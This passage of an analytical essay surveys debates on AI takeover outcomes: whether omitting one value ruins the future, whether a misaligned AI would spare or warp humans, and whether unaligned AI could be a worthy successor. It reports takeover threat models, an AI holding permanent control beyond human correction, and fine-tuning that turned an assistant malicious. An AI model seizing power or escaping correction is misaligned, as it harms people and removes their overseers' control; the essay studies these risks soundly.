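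So the result depends mostly on the assumption that an ignored good can fall to a disastrously low level. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the robot to leave the ignored attributes where they started, the disaster disappears, because anything that raises the robot's score then also makes the person better off. They admit that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things alone.

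They also find that the person can stay safe by changing the robot's goal often enough, provided that the robot works slowly and doesn't waste resources. The person has to keep the ability to make these changes, which people lose in a takeover. An AI in permanent control keeps the same goal unless it decides to change it. If that goal leaves out novelty, the people it rules can't add it when they notice that every day is the same.

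### Ten goods and a hundred units

Most of the goods in Yudkowsky's examples, such as novelty, can't go below zero, so whether a complete lack of one ruins the future depends on how the goods combine to determine its overall value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among ten goods, one of which is novelty. If it values all ten equally, it gives each 10 units, whereas if it ignores novelty and values the rest equally, it gives each of the other nine about 11.1 units.

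If the value of the future is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on each value, the first AI achieves 10 × √10, or about 31.6, and the second achieves 9 × √11.1, or about 30. Leaving out novelty loses a tenth of the total, but spending its resources on the other nine values recovers about half of that loss, so about 95% of the value survives.

Now suppose value is the product of the amounts, each raised to the power 0.1. The first AI achieves a value of 10, and the second achieves zero because one of its amounts is zero. But if novelty gets one unit and the other nine goods get 11 each, the value is 11^0.9, or about 8.7, which is about 87% of what the first AI achieves.

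A harsher rule would judge a future only by whichever good is scarcest. The table compares the three.

| How goods combine | Value left if novelty gets nothing | Value left if novelty keeps one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 95% | 98% |
| Product, each amount to the power 0.1 | 0% | 87% |
| Amount of the scarcest good | 0% | 10% |

When the goods are multiplied together, even a tiny amount of one makes a large difference. If novelty is one of ten equally important goods, a thousandth of a unit of it would preserve about 44% of the value that an AI with the right values could achieve. If novelty carried half of the total weight, a whole unit would preserve only about 20%.

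Much of the dispute depends on how the values of different goods combine, and on whether an AI that doesn't value one good would still leave some of it in place. The first answer probably varies by good. A future without humour seems to keep most of its other value, but losing consciousness seems to undermine other goods too, since friendship and beauty are worth little if nobody experiences them. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that some omissions are fatal and others aren't.

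An AI that lacked a human value might also preserve some of what that value protects for other reasons. For example, an AI that loved discovery but didn't mind repetition would still need to run new experiments, and people living near its laboratories might hear about the results. This is less reassuring for consciousness, because if the AI found a way to do its research without experiencing anything, there might be no consciousness left unless it kept some people or animals.

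### Why most futures may fall short of the best

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that the value of the future may well behave like several factors multiplied together, so that doing badly on one greatly reduces the total. A future of free and happy people could fall far short of the ideal if they were all clones of one another. So could a future with a great variety of happy people who had been engineered to be drones. The same can be true of a single life. Someone with money, friends and good physical health may be no better off than the average person if they have severe depression, even though that is the only thing keeping them from a wonderful life.

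To show how much this matters, they give each of several independent factors a random score between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores to get a future's overall score. With five factors, the average factor scores 0.5, but the average future scores only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores about 0.48. Only around 1.5% of futures in this model score at least half that.

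These figures depend heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. With two factors, the average future would score 0.25, and with twenty, about one in a million. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also criticises the model for ruling out futures that are worse than nothing, which it does if every factor is between 0 and 1. It isn't hard to imagine a civilisation producing such a future, and an AI that had most human values but no objection to suffering might produce one.

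Moorhouse and MacAskill measure every future against the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, so a very low score doesn't mean that the future is bleak. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best must be barren or hollow. Our own world, even without any of its pain and harm, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim about his repeated day, which is that we wouldn't mourn its loss. The product model gives some support to the idea that a future missing one value would lose most of the achievable good, but that doesn't mean the people living in it would have little worth having.

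Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument starts from their point about scale and doesn't rely on the product. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, a perfect society that filled only one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach would miss almost everything it could have achieved. Even a society that filled them all would have to use them extremely well. Some experiences seem many times better than others, and minds unlike ours might have far better ones. The best use of a given amount of matter may therefore be much more valuable than almost any other use, including most of those a well-meaning AI might choose.

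This second argument fits badly with the example of the repeated day. If each parcel of resources contributes its value independently, then the ideal future contains as many copies as possible of the best arrangement of matter. That arrangement could be as large as a planet with a long history, with plenty of room for variety inside each copy. It could also be a short experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In that case, the AI that repeats one perfect experience for ever would be close to doing the right thing, and the AI that insisted on novelty would be wasting resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill list the choice between similarity and diversity as one way a civilisation could go badly wrong, but they don't say which choice would be the mistake.

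A moral view might be more forgiving if it capped the total value of the good things in a future. A civilisation could then waste most of its galaxies and still get close to the cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this doesn't help much if the view adds up bad things separately. Suppose that one happy solar system gets halfway to the cap, and that the view treats bad things the same way. Then one solar system's worth of misery, among all the stars within reach, would cancel half of the value of everything else. An AI that was almost but not quite opposed to suffering could easily allow that much.

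A more forgiving view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. They find this view hard to believe because it implies that a future containing a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally bad things and one happy solar system would be mostly great. Anyone who finds this absurd has less reason to think that an approximately good AI would be good enough. But their argument covers only moral views that assign a number to every outcome, and someone who cares mainly about whether people have enough, or whether anybody has wronged them, may not accept that framework.

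A narrow target can be easy to hit if somebody aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers wanted to fly. An AI with accidental values would also aim very skilfully, but at whatever it happened to value. It would hit the narrow target only if its values included a wish to find out what is best, or already matched what is best closely enough.

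### Whether learning would leave a value out

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the usual argument that very capable AI threatens humanity's survival. According to *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, she doubts that small differences between an AI's values and ours would be catastrophic, and she thinks AI might learn human values well enough. She compares this to an AI that learns from examples what human faces look like and doesn't leave out the nose.

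Grace points out, as Carlsmith reports, that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of small difference. In each, one value (novelty, contact with reality or consciousness) is missing completely and everything else is exactly right. An AI that learned from millions of books would have read about boredom in many of them, so one would expect it to make vaguer mistakes, such as wanting slightly too little novelty or misunderstanding what kind of novelty people like.

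*Formalizing the fragility of values* notes that small changes to a description of our values usually have small effects, at least when those values have a smooth mathematical form. Suppose the ideal amount of novelty is 5 on some scale, and the loss is the square of the distance from the ideal. An AI that aims at 5.1 causes a loss of 0.01, and one that aims at 5.01 causes a loss of 0.0001. But the paper also gives an example of a tiny change with a huge effect. If someone put a minus sign in front of the whole description, an AI that followed it would make the future as bad as it could.

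It is therefore not very informative to call values "slightly different" without saying how. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that if we began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. That may well be true of random changes to a file, but training doesn't change an AI's values one random byte at a time. A change that is small in a file may also be very large for a system that learns from examples.

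Learning can go badly wrong in its own way, though. In the experiments with insecure code, training on a few thousand examples turned a helpful assistant into a malicious one. This was closer to reversing the model's values than to getting the value of novelty slightly wrong, and it happened even though the model had been trained on as much human writing as any other.

The comparison with faces also has a weakness. When an AI draws a face, it produces something similar to the faces it learned from. An AI remaking the world would look for whatever scored highest by its own standards, which is more like searching every possible picture for the one that a face detector rates most highly. That picture might not look like a face at all, even if the detector is very good at recognising faces in photographs. Likewise, an AI could recognise a good life as reliably as any person does and still come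 up with something horrible when it searched for the best life possible.

How worrying this is depends on whether an AI would search that hard. The repeated day requires an AI that insists on the very best day rather than accepting a week of fairly good ones. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that an AI that rapidly rewrote itself into a superintelligence would probably end up maximising a single utility function. But in an economy where many AI systems build their successors, customers might prefer reliable, trustworthy systems, which might be less single-minded. If an AI's values are close to ours and it pursues them in moderation, most of what it does should be acceptable to us.

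### Differences between people

Carlsmith asks what the fragility of value would imply about other humans. The closest thing he has found to a formal argument for fragility is an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once someone aims at it. Within a familiar range, a slightly wrong standard and the right one tend to give similar rankings. Among ordinary soups, a saltier one is often tastier, but the saltiest possible bowl is pure salt. When an AI searches a vast space of possible futures for the one that scores highest by a slightly wrong standard, the high score may be no evidence of how good that future is by the right one.

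Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, since someone would have to show when the two standards diverge and why. But it also applies to people, whose slightly different values might lead them to want very different things if they could remake the universe. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. After that, one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, which are far apart.

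Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and those who only want to prevent suffering support many of the same charities and often think in similar ways. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith also has friends who would accept an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or a life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly all value if they were in charge.

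Taken far enough, this way of thinking leads each of us to trust nobody else with the future. Even reading a book or falling in love would be risky, since it might change your values slightly, and the person you became would then ruin everything by your present standard. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, either small differences in values aren't generally disastrous, or something special keeps the differences between humans from being so.

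One candidate is reflection, since people might come to agree if they knew more and thought for longer. Rob Bensinger predicted that extrapolating his own wishes would give the same answer as extrapolating everybody's. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended properly. It also creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its unusual values, since the world doesn't correct human values either. If careful thought would lead Carlsmith's friends to value novelty, somebody needs to explain why it wouldn't do the same for an AI that had learned its values from human books.

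A more promising reply is that people mostly differ in how much they value things, whereas an AI might not value some of them at all. Suppose, in the example of the ten goods, that value is a product, and that your neighbour cares twice as much about friendship as you do and a little less about everything else. Given control of the 100 units, he would put 20 into friendship and about 8.9 into each of the others. By your standard, his future would still be about 96% as good as yours. Even if friendship made up half of everything he cared about, his future would be about 69% as good. But if he cared nothing for novelty, he would put no units into it, and his future would be worth nothing by your standard.

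This reply lets someone believe that a few omissions would ruin the future without believing that every neighbour is dangerous. However, it doesn't cover everyone, since Carlsmith's friends seem to lack exactly the values that Yudkowsky considers essential. The reply also applies to some AI systems, since one that had absorbed the whole range of human values in odd proportions would be more like the neighbour than like the AI that repeats a single day.

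Others might reply that people's selfish wishes can be satisfied. One person can only eat, wear or live in so much, so even a fairly selfish ruler might leave most of the galaxies to more generous purposes. Carlsmith answers that if this makes humans safer, we should ask whether an AI's strange wishes could be satisfied too. They might be, but the AI would also need some wish that favoured us, or at least a willingness to leave the remaining resources to somebody else once it had all the puzzles it wanted.

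Carlsmith thinks much of the problem comes from imagining anyone as the permanent ruler of the universe. People have never had to find out what neighbours with different values would do with that much power, because laws, rivals and the need to cooperate have held everyone back. He doesn't conclude that having many rulers is safe. A world divided between AI systems that want staples and AI systems that want drawing pins might be more interesting than a world of paperclips, but all the humans could still be dead.

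One reader replied to Carlsmith that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. There are now about 8 billion people, and few of us are worse off for having a smaller share of the world's power than we would if there were 800 million. The reader thought the same might hold for a world of 80 billion people and AI systems, 90% of them AI, as long as the AI systems were part of our culture and didn't band together against us.

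This is a reasonable argument against fearing every AI whose values differ from ours. It is much less reassuring about a takeover, because new members of the population have still needed farmers, doctors and customers, and none of them has been able to overrule everyone else forever.

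## An AI that cares about people slightly or in the wrong way

An AI that controlled thousands of galaxies could look after everyone on Earth with a tiny fraction of its resources. It might therefore do so as long as it cared about people a little, even if its values were not close to ours. Humanity would lose nearly everything beyond Earth, but the people alive at the time could have good lives.

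### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Letting Earth's share of sunlight through would reduce the energy it collected by only about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to send you the money.

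Yudkowsky argues against the view that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. His conclusion applies only to an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He adds that if an AI did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

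The AI would also have to protect people from its own industry, which could ruin the climate long before it had enclosed the Sun. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. Any delay puts some galaxies out of reach, but he thinks the loss would be well under a billionth of what the AI would eventually have, or perhaps a trillionth if it kept people only as software. He also thinks the AI would lose less by keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled than by preserving the Earth, so an AI that cared very slightly might choose the shelter.

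In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill people. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and Earth would freeze if it took all the sunlight. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival. People also could not rely on being useful to the AI for their survival. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and those that remain are kept because some people enjoy having them around.

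A commenter on the post disputed the point about rivals, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would still use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Paul Christiano concluded more generally that if sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak preference for or against them will matter more than those resources.

### Christiano's case for slight kindness

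Christiano argued with Soares about this at length in 2023. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and he wants to avoid one. But he doesn't accept the argument that nearly everyone would die because the AI wouldn't care about them at all.

Christiano defines an agent's kindness as the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity's share is more than a millionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He understands Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. He finds it odd to be so sure that AI would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent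 species we know.

He is hopeful mainly because an AI's preferences will probably be a mess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a thousand separate preferences, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is then 63%. With five thousand preferences, it rises to over 99%. Training also puts little pressure on an AI to lose a preference that barely hurts its performance.

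One objection is that we single out kindness as something to expect from an AI only because we happen to be kind. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether it will be kind, so the question doesn't come from a human quirk. He accepts that it would be a mistake to expect an AI to like art because humans do. His argument therefore gives more reason to hope that an AI would spare us than that it would share our tastes.

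Another objection is that human kindness came from many accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, for example, and couldn't calculate exactly who was related to whom. Christiano answers that having many such causes makes kindness look less unusual, because other kinds of mind probably have accidents of their own that could produce it. Developers, for instance, train AI systems to imitate humans, many of them kind, and reward the systems for seeming kind. He could see such objections lowering the chance of slight kindness to about 50%, or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

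He does find one counterargument persuasive. Humans became kind while they were still fairly stupid, and evolution didn't have time to remove the kindness once they were clever enough to do without it. But training continues to shape an AI as it gets smarter. He thinks training would eventually remove the AI's kindness if being kind often lowered its score.

A later participant in the debate objected that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. Christiano had set such cases aside, since he was discussing only an AI with no strong reason to want people dead or altered. His argument works best for an AI that has no particular use for us, but an AI that had accidentally acquired values about humans could well have one, as farmers do for cows.

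### When a little care isn't enough

An AI that cared slightly about the right thing might still let people die. A commenter in *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* lists several ways this could happen. The AI might kill many people while seizing power, or fail to coordinate with other AI systems that didn't care. Sparing people might take more resources than expected. An AI at war with a rival might refuse to delay even a few days to protect people, because the delay could decide who wins.

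In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because some other civilisation would reward it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed very bad, or several AI systems might be racing each other to expand. The AI might also never get round to keeping people alive. Companies and governments are bad at doing tiny things that take few resources but are unrelated to their main business, and an AI might be too.

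| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion hasn't already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

Altogether, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all living people to die. He describes his notes as rough and the topic as very speculative, and most of the inputs are guesses. Still, the estimates show how someone can think that an AI would probably care a little about people and also expect billions of deaths.

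A reader of the notes put the chance of slight care at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it came from training at about 1%. He argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence would probably have prevented the takeover. If some part of their goal did survive, he expected something like crude simulated humans repeating "amazing work" all day.

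He also described what slight care might look like if it worked. Suppose an AI loses one point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points by giving humans a star to use as they like, and gains 1,000 by using the star itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up a few million stars to avoid that. But it would never give people a star, because it would score 990 points less than by using the star itself. People would survive, perhaps happily, with almost no resources of their own.

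### A small weight on the wrong thing

Soares accepts part of Christiano's argument. He thinks that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, there would be a decent chance of an enjoyable future for the people now alive. But he objects to the assumption that the AI would satisfy those preferences in precisely the right way.

Suppose two AIs each spend nearly everything on puzzles and a billionth of their resources on people. The first spends its billionth on what humanity would want on reflection, and builds a small utopia. The second spends its billionth on something that resembles what humanity would want, and might build terraces where it keeps people like carp. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who hope for slight care imagine the first AI, but that training is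 much more likely to produce the second.

Their main reason is that preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably also change some of it if they had the technology. They might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise want to improve them. Soares gave Christiano a more cheerful example. He might pay $5 for all the fish in the world to get what they want, but he would rather spend the money on fish that also came to understand friendship.

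An AI that would prefer to edit humans is a problem for the argument that an AI would spare people because they need few resources compared with the value of galaxies. Once the AI has set aside a billionth of its resources for humans, it can still choose between keeping them as they are and making them what it would like them to be. The edited humans may need no more resources than the originals.

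Greenblatt would say that an AI had killed people if it rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, or gave people wildly different preferences without their informed consent. Soares similarly doesn't count an "optimized" copy of humanity, like the office creatures in AI 2027, as survival. When two people give different odds that humanity will survive a takeover, they may therefore disagree only about what survival means. One commenter suspected that even heavily optimised humans would still be people in the ways he cared about. He might be right if an AI only made people healthier and better at music, but he would be wrong about the office creatures.

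Yudkowsky and Soares also describe several AIs that want "free people getting what they want" but interpret this differently. One grants every wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter, and it has no safeguards, so humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for it to end. Another keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, but all except the most careful still wish for something that ruins their own mind or life. A third gives people everything they seem to want, including revenge.

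An AI could also rule by the moral values of the 2020s, when it was trained, for tens of thousands of years. If an AI had been trained in 1700 and were still in charge today, it might be enforcing laws that allow slavery.

In the strangest case, an AI decides that nearly all living things count equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Suppose there are ten billion nematodes for every human. If the AI divided its already tiny budget equally among individuals, it would neglect no one by its own standard, but all humans together would get only about one ten-billionth of that budget.

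### Whether good outcomes are rare or bad ones merely possible

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these are examples, not predictions. They think an AI probably wouldn't care about people even this much, and that if it did, the result would be stranger than anything on their list. But they also claim that very few ways of caring slightly lead to a wonderful future, and a list of bad cases can't establish that. Most babysitters do the job adequately, even though one could list just as many ways for them to misunderstand "look after the children".

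Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the babysitter shares so many values with the parents that nobody needs to mention them, and they think an AI wouldn't share them. The main disagreement is over whether it would, and the examples don't settle that. The babysitter is a reasonable comparison if an AI's values are a slightly distorted version of what its developers wanted. If its values are unrelated to what they wanted, any care for people is a coincidence and could take almost any form. Today's models usually understand what people mean by a request, so an unguarded wish is less likely to go wrong through simple misunderstanding. But an AI could understand what people mean by "free" and still want something else.

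Christiano thinks Soares makes kindness sound much harder than it is. When people try to help someone and find that the person hates it, most of them try something else. They don't need to work out what the person would want after centuries of reflection to know that they shouldn't kill him. Christiano accepts that an AI could care about people in a way that conflicts with what they want, but he doubts that almost every kind of care would conflict so badly that the result would be as bad as death.

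Soares answered that the greater danger is that people wouldn't object. Suppose an AI offers everyone a small, safe reduction in anxiety each year, and everyone accepts. After three hundred years, nobody worries about anything, even their children. The people who accepted the first reduction would have been horrified by this result. Soares compared this to giving great power to teenagers, some of whom would commit themselves forever to a foolish philosophy.

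Another participant said that if he were worried about ruining an alien species by granting its wishes, he would just leave the aliens alone. An AI that did this with Earth would avoid most of the disasters on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, without needing a complete theory of what people want. But it would have to care about people running their own lives and accept the results, including wars and diseases it could easily stop. An AI that cared mainly about happiness might be unwilling to do that.

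The debate led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them, or give them power before they had the wisdom to use it, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand, which is still very far from Christiano's own numbers.

Human kindness may be a poor guide for one more reason. According to another participant, people care for each other fairly well today partly because those who received bad care complained for thousands of years and often had the power to force a change. A medieval person with unlimited power might have made his own family miserable while sincerely loving them. After a takeover, people could still complain, but they couldn't force the AI to listen. Christiano's point about trying something else applies only if the AI wants to know whether its help is welcome.

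The examples therefore refute the view that slight care would be enough whatever the AI cared about. They don't show how often slight care would go wrong, and some of the outcomes they describe are much worse than others. Most people would probably rather live by the morals of the 2020s than die, at least if they had grown up with them.

### How shared values can make things worse

A near miss is an outcome in which an AI's values are close to human ones but the remaining error makes the result worse than an empty universe. Brian Tomasik, who writes essays about reducing suffering, has argued that slightly misaligned AI could cause enormous suffering in this way.

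An AI that wants people to exist has a reason to fill the galaxies with conscious beings, whereas one that wants only paperclips has little reason to. If it also wants those people to be happy, the result could be wonderful. But if training made it want people to exist without making it care whether they are happy, it might keep billions of people in pain and prevent them from dying. Almost everyone would prefer the AI that makes paperclips, even though this one has more in common with us.

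Human values also include spite and a taste for revenge. An AI that absorbed these along with the rest could create victims on purpose, or help people torment each other because they seemed to want to. The minus sign from the previous section is an extreme case. An AI would need a detailed description of human standards to make the future as bad as possible by those standards, and an AI with no human values might never have had a reason to use one.

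Soares discusses a similar effect in his essay on superintelligence and the future, where he compares alien species with AI. An alien that shares more of our goals is more likely to affect the things we care about, for better or worse. He therefore expects conscious aliens to create both the best and the worst non-human futures. He thinks this overlap in goals could make the average alien future worse than the average AI future, but he guesses that it makes the alien future better.

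Whether overlap with human values is good on average depends partly on how we weigh suffering against happiness. Suppose an AI that cares about minds has a 90% chance of creating a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of creating one worth −100, while a paperclip maximiser's future is worth 0. On average, the future created by the AI that cares about minds is worth 80. But if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the bad future is worth −1,000, the average falls to −10, and the paperclip maximiser's future is better. So people who agree about what the AI might do could still disagree about whether they wanted it to have acquired human values.

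An AI could also cause suffering without sharing our values. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in a paper on superintelligence and suffering, point out that pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour. If pain is the simplest way to guide behaviour, an AI might build robots or programs that feel it because they work better. People evolved to have some empathy for others, but an AI that ruled alone might have no need for empathy, and could create a vast number of workers without caring that they suffered.

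They also describe something closer to a near miss, an AI that had learned to care only about humans, or minds very like human ones. It might treat people well and ignore the suffering of everything else, including its own subprograms. People on Earth could be delighted with such an AI. How bad it would be overall depends on what it takes to suffer, which nobody knows. There might be a huge number of victims if very simple programs can suffer, but few or none if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

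### How likely the worst outcomes are

Soares gives Strong Dystopia, a future about as bad as physically possible, less than a 0.5% chance in every scenario he considers, whether humans, aliens or AI end up in charge. It would require something actively working against what humans want. He expects even Weak Dystopia, a future worse than nothing but far better than Strong Dystopia, to be fairly rare among alien civilisations. The most likely bad aliens would be conscious sadists, and he thinks there are few of those, though he notes that humans show sadism and consciousness can occur together.

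In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reaches a similar view of AI by a different route. He thinks that because training constantly involves humans, an AI could end up with odd preferences about them, which could lead to universes somewhat worse than an empty one. But he expects that an AI that reflected on its values would usually come to want something less specific than a particular treatment of the people now alive, and that the result would be much less bad than if the AI were deliberately maximising suffering. He mentions one mechanism that could be worse than death, in which an AI harms people, or threatens to, to extort something from another party that cares about them. The AI would have to find such a party and believe that the threat would work.

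Soares's optimism about AI in particular relies on his expectation that an AI built with today's methods would share hardly any of our values and would fill the universe with something dull and unconscious. That would be a terrible waste, but nobody would suffer in it. The possibility that an AI acquires human-like values by accident weakens this reassurance. If a model can absorb friendship and curiosity from human writing, it can also absorb cruelty, and the model that learned from insecure code shows that a small amount of further training can make a model behave like a villain. Such an AI would still have to keep its cruelty after it became far more intelligent, and have some reason to act on it across whole galaxies. Neither seems likely, but accidental kindness would also have to survive the increase in intelligence, and it is hard to be confident that only the kindness would last.

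## Whether the AI's own flourishing could make the future good

An AI that killed everyone, or kept people alive with very few resources, might still live well itself. It could explore the galaxies, talk with its copies and enjoy billions of years of music. If such a life has value, a takeover could be a disaster for humanity and still leave the universe far better than if it were empty.

### Deserving concern and deserving control

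In his 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano describes two ways a universe full of AI could turn out well. The AI could do what people want, or an unaligned AI could flourish on its own terms and we would have reason to be happy for it.

Christiano distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern, for instance because it can suffer, from whether it wants things that we should be glad for it to get. A cruel king deserves an anaesthetic when he has a tooth pulled, but his capacity to suffer is no reason to give him an army. Christiano thinks what the AI wants matters most for the long-run future. He worries that compassionate people will go from arguing for the welfare of AI to arguing that whatever it chooses to do is fine.

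Many people feel that we should wish AI well as we wish our children well, even if it grows up to do things we wouldn't. Christiano replies that a company is just as good a comparison. We might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising profit, or some distorted version of it, rather than automated children who make strange art across the galaxies. Such a future might be valuable in itself, but that isn't obvious.

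Developers could also make an automated PepsiCo that is better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. This worry has become more pressing since 2018, because an assistant that learned to talk from human writing can describe hopes and fears convincingly whether or not it has any. Christiano also acknowledges the opposite danger of denying sympathy to AIs that deserve it, since people have often treated deserving creatures terribly.

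### The good-successor test

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future under the successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

Few unaligned AIs would pass this test. An AI that built a future 80% as good as an aligned AI's would fail, although most people would call that future wonderful. Uncertainty makes the test harder to pass. If someone thinks an AI has an 85% chance of doing as well as an aligned one, and would otherwise create nothing of value, its expected value is only 85% of an aligned AI's. That person should refuse to hand over control.

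How good a successor AI would need to be depends on the alternative. If the alternative were a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of an aligned AI, the successor would need to be worth only 0.4 times as much as an aligned AI, so a civilisation in serious trouble could reasonably accept an AI that would not be good enough in Christiano's version of the gamble. The threshold also depends on whether aliens could use our part of the universe. One commenter pointed out that if worthwhile alien life could someday do so, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all, because it would take the aliens' share as well. If the aliens would do 0.3 times as well as an aligned AI, extinction is worth 0.3 and Christiano's gamble is worth 0.93.

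Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI might recover 25% of the expected value we lose by failing to build an aligned one. He was very unsure, and said that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. The figure is an average, so we can't tell from it how many unaligned AIs would be good successors. It would be 25% if one in four did as well as an aligned AI and the rest did nothing worthwhile, but also if every one did a quarter as well as an aligned AI, in which case none would be a good successor.

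### Treating an AI as we would want aliens to treat us

Christiano disputes a view he often met in the AI alignment community, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His first argument appeals to the golden rule. He wants to help people who could never repay him, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens, and would be uneasy if people on Earth took advantage of people on Alpha Centauri. If aligning AI is very hard, an unaligned AI may be in the position of those aliens, and we have power over it only because we got here first. A good "cosmic citizen" might hand control to it rather than take a serious risk of extinction.

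Christiano says he would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we do. In practice it wouldn't. The golden rule loses some of its force when the other party would never follow it, and the automated PepsiCo seems very unlikely to give up a universe for our sake.

His second argument, which he calls insane, describes an AI that does come from roughly the same range. In it, we simulate an Earth-like planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. They would live on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, so they could soon overtake us. An ecological disaster couldn't easily kill them, and they would find it easier than we would to keep up with any AI they built.

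If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, and some counterparts of its people would receive another. With a hundred civilisations, living beings would still control every world, whereas if each civilisation took the gamble, about ten would go extinct. Christiano thinks the swap would be much better for everyone.

But a selfish civilisation could accept a new world without giving up its old one. So Christiano would test the simulated people and release them only if they would hand over their own world in the same situation. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times as much computing. He adds that even selfish people have a reason to cooperate, because they might be in such a simulation themselves, and showing that they would hand over their world may be how they get out.

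A commenter noted that the aliens must be good at judging other civilisations as well as generous. If they would give their world to anybody, handing ours to them is as risky as handing it to a random civilisation. We would therefore have to predict how they would judge others, who would in turn be judging others. The commenter thought this might be about as difficult as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could test the aliens in a huge range of situations, and could probably recruit some of them to explain the rest.

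The scheme is extremely impractical, but Christiano uses it only to show that some unaligned AI could be a good successor. If one could, he thinks many probably could, and it becomes important to work out which ones. He has a weak intuition that small details of a civilisation's history don't matter much. For example, he doubts that people from a simulated world would be worth less if its planets were 10% smaller than ours.

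An AI with accidental values could be fairly close to such people, because it learned from what a real civilisation wrote, but nobody would have tested it. Unlike a handover, a takeover would also be some evidence that the AI doesn't follow the golden rule, because the AI would be seizing the world from people who want to keep it.

### Three reasons to care who inherits the universe

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett is more hopeful than Christiano. He considers what three moral views imply about AI alignment and about delaying AI to work on alignment.

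| Moral view | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
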